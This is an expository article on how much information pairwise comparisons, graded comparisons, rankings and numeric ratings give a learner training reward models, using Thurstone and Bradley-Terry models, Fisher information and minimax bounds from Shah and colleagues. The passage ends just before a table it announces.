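# How much comparisons and ratings tell a learner: information content and sample complexity

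## Questions put to raters and how their answers are modelled

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Market researchers do it with consumers, online courses do it when students grade one another's work, and it now plays a large part in training chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure for chatbots. People judge replies that a language model has written. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgements as a score, and then train the language model towards replies with high scores. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so it is useful to know how much information each one gives a learner, which depends in part on the form of the question.

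Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the chatbot writes two replies. A developer can ask a rater which reply is better, and the answer is a comparison. The developer can instead ask the rater to score each reply from 1 to 10, which gives two ratings. A third option is a graded comparison, in which the rater picks from options such as "slightly better" and "much better". This records the strength of the preference as well as its direction, and can record a tie if the options include one. With more than two replies, the rater can rank all K of them (a K-wise ranking) or name only the best (a K-wise choice).

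Developers use several of these forms. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected graded comparisons for over 40,000 pairs of replies, with six options that run from "much better" to "slightly better" for each side and no option for a tie. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first rated each of two replies on five-point scales and then gave a graded comparison of the two. Language models can also be raters, and *AIR* (2025) contains a prompt that has one score a reply from 0 to 9.

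Research on this choice addresses two questions: when a richer answer provably reduces the amount of data a learner needs, and when noise or bias in the richer answers cancels that gain. A ten-point score can carry more information than a comparison because it has ten possible values instead of two, but it can also be noisier. A rater may be unsure whether a reply deserves a 6 or a 7 and still have no doubt that it is better than the other one.

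### Models of a noisy answer

Raters do not always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 cases where they had called it slightly better. These samples are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference, but the pattern fits the standard models of comparison, which assume that answers vary at random and vary less when the two replies differ more in quality.

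The models all assume that each item has a true score that nobody observes, and that an answer is a noisy reading of one or more of these scores. As a running example, suppose three replies have true scores w₁ = 7, w₂ = 6 and w₃ = 5. The gap between two replies is the difference between their true scores, so replies 1 and 2 have a gap of 1.

The Gaussian model of a rating adds a random error to the true score:

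y = w + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_c.

If σ_c is 1, a rater gives reply 1 a score above 8 with probability 0.16, because 8 lies one standard deviation above 7. The model does not account for the whole-number steps of real scales or their upper limit of 10.

For comparisons the oldest of the standard models is that of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, from 1927. The rater perceives the gap plus a normal error with standard deviation σ, and names reply 1 if the sum is positive. So

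P(1 beats 2) = Φ((w₁ − w₂)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1 the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. A more general version, which *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives, lets each item have its own noise, σ₁ and σ₂, and puts √(σ₁² + σ₂²) in place of σ.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

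P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁ − w₂)/σ)).

A gap of 1 with σ = 1 now gives 0.73. This is lower than in Thurstone's model because σ is a standard deviation there but only a scale parameter in Bradley-Terry, and logistic noise of scale 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.8. When the noise has the same standard deviation in both models, the two curves are close (at this gap, 0.86 for Bradley-Terry and 0.84 for Thurstone). According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Reward models are also usually trained with Bradley-Terry, but a function r of the prompt and the reply replaces the fixed score w, and the probability depends on the difference between two values of r. The learner then has to find a function that also works for replies no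 rater has seen.

Large gaps between scores are hard to estimate in both comparison models. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One reply names Jacob Zuma and the other, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa. If nearly every rater would make the same choice, a learner can tell that the gap is large but hardly how large. Under Bradley-Terry with σ = 1, the higher-scoring reply wins 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that the worst-case error in the estimated scores is unbounded unless the true scores are bounded, so they assume a score range B, meaning that no true score lies further than B from zero. The Gaussian rating model needs no such bound,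 because its error is the same size wherever the score lies.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to K items. It builds a ranking from the top down: the rater picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to e^w (taking σ = 1). For the three replies,

P(1, then 2, then 3) = e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁶ + e⁵) × e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49.

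The first factor alone is the probability that a rater picks reply 1 in a K-wise choice. The exact reverse of the true order has a probability of 0.02. Fang and colleagues explain that the same formula also results from adding an independent error to each true score and sorting the results, if the errors are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. In this view, the rater has K noisy scores but reports only their order.

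Under Plackett-Luce, the odds between two replies never depend on which other replies are shown, but raters may not behave this way. Suppose raters see only replies 1 and 2, and reply 2 wins 27% of the time. If a near-copy of reply 1 with the same score is added, reply 2's share drops to 16% in the model, although a rater who preferred reply 2 presumably still does. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem. It matters for any claim about K-wise answers that relies on the model, because one chatbot's replies to the same prompt are often near-copies.

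Modelling graded comparisons also requires a rule that converts the perceived gap into a grade. A simple rule puts thresholds on Thurstone's noisy gap. Suppose the rater reports a tie when the perceived gap is below 0.5 in either direction, "slightly better" when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and "much better" when it is above 1.5. For replies 1 and 2 with σ = 1, the rater then calls reply 1 slightly better with probability 0.38, calls it much better with probability 0.31, reports a tie with probability 0.24, and prefers reply 2 with probability 0.07. If the rater could report the perceived gap as an exact number, the answer would be the true gap plus Gaussian noise, which Shah and colleagues call the paired cardinal model.

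All of these models place the items on a single line. If reply 1 beats reply 2 at least half the time and reply 2 does the same to reply 3, then reply 1 must beat reply 3 at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models therefore cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ten items make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the models use only nine free numbers. Estimates of how many answers a learner needs depend on this reduction, and where people's preferences do run in circles, those estimates describe a simpler problem than the real one.

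### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

Ten items need only nine numbers because comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding 3 to every true score in the example changes the replies' scores from 7, 6 and 5 to 10, 9 and 8. The gaps stay the same, and so do all the probabilities under Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. By convention, statisticians either require the scores to sum to zero, which turns 7, 6 and 5 into 1, 0 and −1, or set one reference item to zero and measure the rest from it.

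If raters compare reply 1 only with reply 2, and reply 3 only with reply 4, the learner cannot rank reply 1 against reply 3, because adding the same amount to both scores in one pair leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The learner can rank all the items only if the compared pairs link them into one connected network. Comparisons also don't determine the unit of measurement. Doubling every score and σ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an analyst must know σ or take it as the unit.

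Comparisons leave more than a single number unknown in a reward model. Raters normally compare replies to the same prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the difference. For example, the learner can find out which of two answers to a question about a carpet is better, but not whether either is better than an answer to a question about South Africa.

A plain comparison is enough for picking the better of two replies, but it cannot express whether either is good enough. Annotators for both HelpSteer datasets could make that absolute judgement by choosing an extra option, "Neither response is valid". Ratings, unlike comparisons, have a zero point, at least in the Gaussian model, where every rater reads the scale in the same way.

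### Measures of information and of cost

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the unknown scores. If the learner thinks two replies are equally likely to be the better one, a comparison by a rater who never errs supplies 1 bit about which is better, and a comparison by a rater who answers at random supplies 0 bits. The amount depends on the learner's prior beliefs, so the same question supplies less information once the learner can predict its answer.

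Fisher information requires no prior beliefs about the true score. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes with the true score, and is defined as the expected square of the slope of the log-probability. The variance of any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, is at least the inverse of the Fisher information. A Gaussian rating has Fisher information 1/σ_c², and the information from independent answers adds. If σ_c = 2, 100 independent ratings of one reply have a total Fisher information of 25, so any unbiased estimate of the reply's score from those ratings has a standard deviation of at least 0.2.

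To compare whole methods of data collection, theorists often use the minimax risk. Write ŵ for an estimate of the list of true scores w. The minimax risk is

inf over estimators ŵ, sup over true scores w, of E‖ŵ − w‖²,

that is, the expected squared error of the best estimator when the true scores are the ones that suit it worst. The worst case is there for a reason. An estimator that ignored the data and always answered 7 would be perfect for reply 1 and useless in general. For Gaussian ratings spread evenly over d items, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, give a minimax risk per item of dσ_c²/n, where n is the total number of ratings. Ten items, 1,000 ratings and σ_c = 2 make 0.04, the square of the 0.2 above.

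Sample complexity is the number of data points a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. If the average of 100 ratings of a reply has a standard deviation of 0.2, halving that to 0.1 takes 400 ratings. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, the samples are interactions with the environment, most of which need no human. Query complexity counts only the answers that people give. If a simulated robot makes 10,000 attempts at a task before it performs well, and a person compares 200 pairs of those attempts, the robot has used 10,000 samples and 200 queries.

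The number of queries is a rough measure of the rater's effort. A ranking of four replies counts as one query, although it orders six pairs and takes the rater longer than a single comparison.

### The argument that ratings must be better

A short argument appears to show that ratings are the better choice. If a rater scores two replies, anyone can turn the ratings into a comparison by putting the higher score first, but nobody can recover the ratings from the comparison. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about an unknown quantity. The comparison therefore carries at most as much information about the true scores as the ratings did, and by this argument a developer loses nothing by asking for ratings. One might object that the rater has to give two answers to produce one comparison, but with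 ten items, ten ratings are enough to order all 45 pairs.

Shah and colleagues set out this argument in 2014 to dispute it. They accept the theorem but object to an unstated premise, that both answers come from the same noisy judgement. Sorting two ratings produces the comparison they imply, but a rater who looks at the two replies and picks one is giving a separate answer. That answer has the same error rate only if people compare by silently scoring each reply, with their usual error, and choosing the higher score.

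The premise that raters compare by silent scoring can be tested. The difference between two independent errors, each with standard deviation σ_c, has standard deviation √2σ_c, so under this premise σ = √2σ_c. In the running example with σ_c = 1, sorted ratings would put reply 1 ahead of reply 2 in 76% of cases. If raters who compare the replies directly choose reply 1 in 84% of cases, then σ is 1, and the direct comparison is less noisy than any comparison obtained by sorting ratings. The data-processing inequality would then not apply, because the comparison is no longer a function of the ratings. Comparisons could then be the better choice, but need not be, since a comparison still discards the size of the gap.

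The factor √2 assumes independent errors, but a rater in a generous mood may add a point to both replies. Subtracting the scores cancels the shared part of the error. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the difference falls from √2σ_c to σ_c. A σ below √2σ_c could therefore come from correlated errors rather than from a separate way of judging. The cancellation works only when the same person scores both replies, so a developer who pools ratings from different people loses it.

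The other complication is that real scales require rounding, whereas the Gaussian model allows a score of 6.4. HelpSteer2-Preference has ratings and graded comparisons for the same pairs, and the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Sorting the ratings yields only a tie for these pairs, even if people do compare replies by silently scoring each one. A finer scale would recover some of the lost preferences if raters can use the extra steps reliably.

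Shah and colleagues doubt that people compare items by first scoring each one. To test this, they randomly assigned crowd workers to do the same tasks as either comparisons or ratings, and counted the mistakes.

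## How many bits one answer can carry

A rating can be noisier than a comparison and still tell the learner more. How much noisier depends on how much information each can carry. An answer with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits, and it carries that much only if the rater never errs and the learner considers all m values equally likely beforehand. The maximum is 1 bit for a comparison, 2.3 bits for a five-point rating and 3.3 bits for a ten-point rating. If raters give almost every reply a 6, 7, 8 or 9, the ten-point scale has only four values in practice, and its maximum drops to about 2 bits.

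A K-wise choice has K possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 2 bits for naming the best of four replies. A ranking of K replies has K! possible answers. Four replies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

A ranking of four replies orders six pairs but carries fewer than 6 bits. Six independent yes-or-no answers could form 64 patterns, but 40 of those contain a circle, such as 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, which no ranking can produce. The calculation is simpler with three replies. Suppose the learner considers all six orders equally likely. The answer for replies 1 and 2 carries 1 bit. If reply 1 wins, three orders remain, and reply 2 beats reply 3 in only one of them. The answer for replies 2 and 3 is therefore partly predictable and carries 0.92 bits. If reply 2 beats reply 3, the order is settled and the last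 pair carries no information. Otherwise the last pair carries 1 bit, so its average is 0.67 bits. The three answers together carry 2.58 bits, or log₂ 6.

A ranking of ten replies orders 45 pairs but carries at most 21.8 bits, so a learner that treats it as 45 separate comparisons will be overconfident. The gap between the number of pairs and the number of bits grows with the length of the list.

Some simulations roughly follow these ceilings. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that ranking three options taught a learner as much per question as choosing the best of five, and the ceilings are close, at 2.58 and 2.32 bits. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) used simulated annotators to train a program to sort words into positive and negative. To reach 75% accuracy, the program needed 1,310 questions when each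 answer was a single label, 468 when the annotator chose one word out of four and labelled it, and 191 when the annotator ranked four words and marked where the positive ones ended. The ceilings for these answers are 1, 3 and 6.9 bits (the paper prints about 4.3 for the last, but its own formula, log₂ 5!, gives 6.9). Compared with single labels, the other two forms reduced the number of questions by factors of 2.8 and 6.9, almost exactly in line with the ceilings. One should not expect so close a match in general, because it requires noise to remove about the same share of the information from each kind of answer. People also take longer to rank options, so the form that gives the most bits per answer may not give the most bits per second.

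### Subtracting the noise

The information in a noisy answer is a difference between two entropies. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is, and for an answer with two possible values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses the general rule:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the true scores).

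The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The second is the rater's own randomness, the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true scores. For a comparison, the first term is at most 1 bit. If the rater picks the better reply with probability 0.9, the second term is 0.47 bits, so the answer carries at most 0.53 bits. If that probability is 0.75, the answer carries at most 0.19 bits, just over a third as much.

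The second term also explains why an unpredictable answer need not be informative. If the learner knows that two replies are equally good, the rater is equally likely to choose either, so both terms are 1 bit and their difference is zero. In the experiments of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), an older rule for selecting questions produced several pairs that users could not tell apart, and a rule based on the difference between the two terms avoided such pairs.

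For a Gaussian rating, if the true scores also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the rule gives

information = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ_c²).

With s = 2 and σ_c = 1, a rating carries 1.16 bits. With σ_c = 2 it carries 0.5 bits, slightly less than a comparison that is right 90% of the time, although the rating is about one reply's score and the comparison is about which of two replies is better. For a rating to carry 3.3 bits, the most a ten-point scale allows, the true scores would have to vary about ten times as much as the rater's errors. Few raters are likely to be that consistent, so noise usually limits the information in a ten-point rating more than the number of points does.

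A fairer test of the two forms keeps the judgement the same and changes only the report. Suppose a rater perceives the gap between two replies' scores with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and reports either the exact perceived gap or only its sign, which is a comparison under Thurstone's model. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, gaps between randomly chosen replies have a standard deviation of 2.8. With σ = 1, the exact number carries 1.58 bits about the true gap and the sign carries 0.65 bits, or 41% as much. With σ = 4, the number carries 0.29 bits and the sign 0.17, or 59% as much. Reporting only the sign loses a smaller share of the information when the judgement is noisier, because more of the detail in the exact number is error.

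### One number is worth about 1.57 signs

Fisher information makes this comparison exact for a learner who already knows the gap roughly and wants to measure it more precisely. If the true gap is g, the rater perceives z = g + ε, where ε has standard deviation σ. When the rater reports z itself, the slope of the log-probability with respect to g is (z − g)/σ². The Fisher information is the expected square of that slope, which is σ²/σ⁴ = 1/σ².

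If the rater reports only the sign, the answer favours reply 1 with probability P = Φ(g/σ). Write P′ for the slope of P with respect to g. The slope of the log-probability is P′/P when reply 1 wins and −P′/(1 − P) when it loses. Weighting the squares by P and 1 − P gives

I(g) = P′²/P + P′²/(1 − P) = P′² / (P(1 − P)).

Here P′ = φ(g/σ)/σ, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At a gap of zero, φ² is 1/(2π) and P(1 − P) is ¼, so

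I(0) = 2/(πσ²) ≈ 0.64/σ².

The sign of a report keeps 64% of its information about a small gap, so it takes π/2, or about 1.57, signs to carry as much information as one exact report. A learner who needs 100 exact reports to estimate a small gap to a given precision would need 157 comparisons. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, prove that with Gaussian noise no other way of reducing each report to one bit does better in the long run, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

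The factor of 1.57 also gives a break-even point. Its square root is 1.25, so when the gap is near zero, a comparison is more informative than a number if asking for the number raises the standard deviation of the perceived gap by more than 25%.

### Large gaps

The 64% holds only at a gap of zero. When the gap is large, the rater almost always gives the same answer, and P hardly changes with g. The table shows how much of the number's Fisher information the sign keeps under Thurstone's model. It also shows how many bits one comparison carries about which reply is better, for a learner who knows the size of the gap and considers both directions equally likely.

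| True gap | Better reply wins | Bits about which reply is better | Share of information about the gap's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 64% |
| 1σ | 84% | 0.37 | 44% |
| 2σ | 98% | 0.84 | 13% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 0.99 | 1.5% |

The last two columns run in opposite directions. At a gap of 3σ, one comparison nearly settles which reply is better but reveals almost nothing about how much better it is. At a gap of zero, there is no order to learn, but a hundred evenly split answers show that the gap is close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.13σ. How useful a comparison is therefore depends on whether the learner wants the order of the replies or the distances between them.

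For Bradley-Terry the formula is simpler, because the slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p)/σ, where p is the probability that reply 1 wins. Substituting it for P′ gives

I(g) = p(1 − p)/σ².

The Fisher information in the sign is highest when the gap is zero, at 0.25/σ². Observing the exact gap with logistic noise would give 1/(3σ²), so the sign keeps at most 75% of that information in this model, somewhat more than in Thurstone's. The information falls to 36% of its maximum when one reply wins 90% of the time, and to 4% when it wins 99% of the time.

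A learner needs far more comparisons to estimate a large gap than a small one. When σ = 1, estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 comparisons if the gap is near zero, 600 if it is 5 and 12,000 if it is 8.

How much information a comparison keeps also depends on the model. At a gap of four standard deviations of the noise, a comparison keeps about 0.2% of the number's information under Bradley-Terry and 0.06% under Thurstone. The two curves are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, so a precise estimate of a very large gap depends mostly on the assumed shape of the noise.

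Kipnis and Duchi show that a learner can handle distant values if it controls the questions. In their problem, each one-bit answer indicates whether a noisy reading lies above a cut-off, and the loss stays at 1.57 only if the cut-off is close to the true value. The learner can estimate the value roughly from a first batch of answers and move the cut-off there once, which keeps the loss at 1.57 in the long run. With comparisons, the learner moves the cut-off by choosing an opponent of similar quality, which is one reason to choose questions based on earlier answers.

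For a reward model the size of the gap is only part of the matter. In the simplest kind, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the prompt and the reply, and the learner has to estimate the weights. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of one comparison as

p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ,

where Δφ is the list of differences between the two replies' features. This matrix has rank one, which means that a comparison supplies information about a single combination of weights. Two replies that differ only in length can reveal how much raters care about length and nothing else. The language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features, so a learner that uses them needs at least 4,096 comparisons before the data alone can determine every weight. Larger differences between the features also help, until they make the gap so large that p(1 − p) collapses.

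### How many levels a scale needs

An exact number and a sign are the two extremes, and real scales lie between them. In *Note on Grouping*, the statistician Cox (1957) asked how to sort measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for the normal distribution. The Fisher information of a grouped measurement follows from the definition used above. As a share of the information in the exact number, it is

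sum over groups of (φ(a) − φ(b))² / (Φ(b) − Φ(a)),

where a and b are the edges of the group, measured from the true score in standard deviations of the noise. With two groups that meet at the true score, each group contributes 0.399²/0.5 = 0.32, and the sum is the familiar 64%.

With the best cut points, three levels keep 81% of the information, four keep 88% and five keep 92%. The best cut points for three levels are 0.61 standard deviations either side of the true score, and for five levels they are 0.38 and 1.24 on each side. Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, searched for the best cut points by computer and found that eight levels keep 96.5%. They also found that evenly spaced cut points do almost as well, and that 16 levels are enough for practical purposes. Ten levels keep about 98%, so a developer who replaces a five-point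 scale with a ten-point one gains at most about 6% more information, and could lose that gain if the finer scale makes raters slightly less consistent.

These figures assume that the cuts are centred on the true score, but one fixed scale cannot be centred on every reply. On a ten-point scale with whole-number steps and σ_c = 1, a reply in the middle of the scale keeps 92% of the information. A reply with a true score of 10 keeps only 64%, because the rater must give a 10 even when the perceived score is higher. Comparisons lose information in a similar way, but more severely, when the gap between the two replies is large.

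Steps that are wide compared with the noise cause a different loss. *Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values* (2018) shows that the information then depends on where the true value falls between two cut points. If a reply's true score is 7, a very steady rater with σ_c = 0.1 answers 7 every time, and the learner can't tell whether the score is 6.8 or 7.2. A rater with σ_c = 1 sometimes answers 6 or 8, and the learner can use the balance between those answers to locate the score within the step. After 100 such ratings, the learner can estimate the score to within about 0.1. Engineers sometimes add noise to measurements for this reason, a technique called dithering. Preference data is usually noisy enough already, and rounding does little harm when raters vary by a point or so.

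Levels help comparisons more than they help ratings because they reduce the information lost at large gaps. With σ = 1 and cut points at ±0.5 and ±1.5, the five-grade comparison from the earlier example keeps 91% of the exact number's information at a gap of zero, while a plain comparison keeps 64%. The figures are 64% and 13% at a gap of 2, and 27% and 1.5% at a gap of 3. The grades therefore increase the information by less than half for two replies of similar quality, but multiply it by almost 19 at a gap of 3. These figures assume that the learner knows the cut points and that every rater uses the same ones. The gain shrinks if the learner has to estimate them.

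However many levels a rating scale has, one judgement carries at most 1/σ² of information, so getting more requires more judgements. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with exact calculations for Gaussian readings. Each additional independent sign adds 2/π of the information in one exact reading, whereas additional bits about the same reading soon add almost nothing. Four separate signs take 4 bits to record and carry as much information as 2.5 exact readings. A single reading on a 16-level scale also takes 4 bits but carries only 0.99 of the information in one exact reading. Many coarse answers are therefore better if the main constraint is the number of bits recorded. In preference elicitation the main constraint is usually the rater's attention, and four comparisons require four judgements instead of one.

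### Bits that do not affect the decision

Mutual information counts every reduction in uncertainty about the scores, whether or not it helps the learner choose. Suppose a developer wants only the best of four replies, and the rater never errs. A full ranking carries 4.6 bits, but only 2 of them identify the best reply, and a K-wise choice supplies the same 2. The other 2.6 bits give the order of the other three replies, which the developer will discard. If the rater can err, the lower places are also slightly useful, because the reply ranked second may actually be the best.

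A learner's estimate of the reward can improve a lot while its choice of actions improves only a little. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents a method that selects comparisons for their expected information, and tests it with ten simulated users on two navigation tasks, one on a small grid and one on street maps. The error in the learned reward was 84% lower than with the best rival method on the grid and 97% lower on the maps, but the accuracy of the resulting policy (the program's choice of actions) rose by only 5 percentage points on the grid and 1 on the maps. The policy had little room to improve on the maps because it was already about 90% accurate before the first question, even though the learner still had the reward badly wrong.

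The same reasoning makes the loss of information at large gaps less worrying for chatbots than it first appears. Developers usually penalise the language model during training for moving away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues give the best possible result of such training, in which each reply's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/τ) and rescaled, where r is the reply's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If two replies start out equally likely, the trained model produces the better of the two with probability

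1 / (1 + e^(−gap/τ)),

leaving all other replies aside. With τ = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry curve with σ = 1, so it exceeds 99% for a gap of 5 as well as for a gap of 8. Comparisons can barely distinguish those two gaps, but the trained model would behave almost identically in either case. With a stronger penalty the distinction matters more. At τ = 5, the probabilities are 73% and 83%, and a learner that cannot tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 8 will train a noticeably different chatbot.

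## Proofs on estimating fixed items: comparisons against ratings

A developer usually wants scores for many replies but can collect only a fixed number of answers about them. Shah and colleagues published the central result on this problem in 2014 and extended it in 2015 and 2016. With d items and n answers, the summed squared error of the estimated scores is proportional to d²/n in the worst case, for both comparisons and ratings. Doubling the number of answers therefore halves the error, and scoring twice as many items with the same accuracy per item takes twice as many answers.

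By the theorem, comparisons and ratings differ only by a constant factor, which depends on the noise and the score range B but not on d or n. The advantage of ratings therefore does not grow with the number of items or the amount of data, even though a ten-point rating can carry over three times as many bits as a comparison.

### What the theorem assumes

The developer fixes the list of pairs in advance, and raters answer independently. The true scores sum to zero and stay within the score range B. The probability that one item beats another is F(gap/σ), and the learner knows σ and the curve F. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model both fit this description.

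The curve F also has to be strongly log-concave, which means that for some number γ > 0,

−(log F)″(t) ≥ γ for every t between −2B/σ and 2B/σ.

The condition matters because the learner in the proof uses maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed answers most probable. The condition ensures that the log-probability of the answers has a single peak and a minimum curvature as the scores vary, so scores far from the peak make the answers clearly less probable. For Bradley-Terry the curvature is F(1 − F), the same factor that sets the Fisher information of a comparison. It falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.105 at a gap of 2σ and 0.0003 at a gap of 8σ. Without a bound on the scores, the curvature could be arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive γ would satisfy the condition.

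A short argument by Shah and colleagues shows why the worst-case error is unbounded without B. Suppose the higher-scoring reply wins all n comparisons. Each win has probability at least ½, so this happens with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, however large or small the gaps between scores are. True scores of 1, 0 and −1 fit these answers, but 100, 0 and −100 fit them even better. Whatever estimate the learner gives, the true scores can be scaled up until they are as far from it as we like. The probability of these answers stays at or above 1/2ⁿ, so the expected error can be made arbitrarily large.

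### Where d²/n comes from

Both halves of the proof for comparisons start with an easier quantity, the squared error in the estimated gaps between scores, averaged over the questions that raters answered. If raters compare all pairs equally often, this average is 2/(d − 1) times the summed squared error of the scores. So if the average is proportional to d/n, the summed error is proportional to d²/n.

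The upper bound shows that maximum likelihood achieves this rate. At the true scores, the slope of the log-likelihood would be zero if the answers contained no noise. Noise tilts it slightly, and the peak moves away from the truth by at most the tilt divided by the curvature. The tilt is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it shrinks as n grows, and strong log-concavity keeps the curvature from vanishing. In the 2016 version, Shah and colleagues bound the average gap error by a constant times

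(ζ²/γ²) σ²d/n,

where ζ is the steepest slope of F divided by F(1 − F) at the largest allowed gap. For Bradley-Terry with B = σ, these definitions give γ = 0.105 and ζ = 2.38, so the factor ζ²/γ² is about 510. (The paper prints 0.25 and 1.43 for this case, which do not match its own definitions.)

The lower bound shows that no other method can achieve a better rate. It uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory about guessing which of many candidates produced some data. The proof has three steps:

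1. Choose a large set of candidate score lists, each pair of which differs by a squared distance of at least some multiple of δ². A theorem about error-correcting codes guarantees that the size of this set can grow exponentially with d.
2. Show that n answers barely distinguish the candidates. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the data favour the true candidate over a rival on a logarithmic scale. It is at most ζn/σ² times the average squared difference between the candidates' gaps, which is of order δ²/d.
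3. Apply Fano's inequality. If the divergence is well below the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is of order d, no method can reliably name the right one.

The divergence stays small enough as long as nδ²/(σ²d) is below a small multiple of d, so δ² can be as large as a multiple of σ²d²/n. A learner that cannot tell such candidates apart must sometimes make an error of about that size.

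For ratings, we can calculate the error directly. Each item has an error of σ_c²d/n, as before, so the summed error over all d items is σ_c²d²/n, which is 0.4 in the earlier example of ten items and 1,000 ratings.

Proposition 5 of the 2015 preprint gives a different formula for the summed error, σ_c²d/n, which would be 0.04 in this example. That is the error per item, and the 2014 version labels it correctly. The preprint's bounds for comparisons have the same mistake, and their d/n contradicts the d²/n in its Theorem 2. The same factor of d is missing for both formats, so it cancels when one compares them.

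### A rule with a wide undecided region

Shah and colleagues turn the bounds into a rule for choosing between the formats. If b_l(σ, B) and b_u(σ, B) are the constants in the lower and upper bounds for comparisons, then

- comparisons have the lower worst-case error when b_u(σ, B)σ² < σ_c²;
- ratings have the lower worst-case error when b_l(σ, B)σ² > σ_c².

The theorem does not establish whether comparisons or ratings are better in cases that fall between these two conditions. The 2014 version suggests that a developer collect a few answers of each kind on items with known scores, estimate both noise levels, and then apply the bounds.

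The rule is hard to use in practice because its constants are so far apart. In the 2014 version they are 0.0008κ and 5/κ² for Thurstone's model, where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)). With B = σ, comparisons are certain to have lower error only if σ_c is more than 100 times σ, and ratings only if σ_c is below 0.004σ. Even as B shrinks towards zero, the most favourable case, the undecided region for σ_c runs from 0.014σ to 8.9σ, and any realistic pair of noise levels falls inside it. The theorem establishes how the error scales with d and n, but a developer who has measured σ and σ_c still doesn't know which format to use. Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

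### The break-even point for items of similar quality

One can calculate the boundary exactly when there are many answers and the gaps are small. The calculation below is not in any of the three versions, but it requires only their formula for measured differences and the amount of information lost by reporting only the sign of a difference.

Suppose first that raters compare all pairs equally often and report each perceived gap as an exact number. Every answer involves two items, so each item takes part in 2n/d answers, twice as many as with ratings. The summed error is

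σ²(d − 1)²/(2n).

Raters who report only which item is better supply 2/π of the information when gaps are small, which multiplies the error by π/2:

comparison error = πσ²(d − 1)²/(4n).

Comparisons only locate scores relative to their average, so for a fair test the learner should subtract the average from the ratings as well. This lowers their summed error slightly, from σ_c²d²/n to σ_c²d(d − 1)/n. The ratio is then

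comparison error / rating error = (d − 1)πσ² / (4dσ_c²).

With many items, comparisons and ratings are equally useful per answer when σ² = (4/π)σ_c², or about 1.27σ_c². A comparison can therefore be somewhat noisier than a rating, with σ up to 1.13σ_c, and still be as useful. The threshold for σ² is higher for short lists, at 1.41σ_c² with ten items and 2.55σ_c² with two.

If raters compare two replies by silently scoring each with independent errors, then σ² = 2σ_c². With many items, the error from comparisons is 1.57 times the error from the same number of ratings. With only two items, the ratio is 0.79, so comparisons are more accurate, but each one requires two silent ratings and counts as one answer.

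Measuring the budget in answers favours comparisons, because a rater reads two replies to compare them and only one to rate it. If the budget is instead a number of replies read, the developer gets half as many comparisons, and the ratio doubles. The table gives both ratios for a long list of items with small gaps. Values below 1 favour comparisons.

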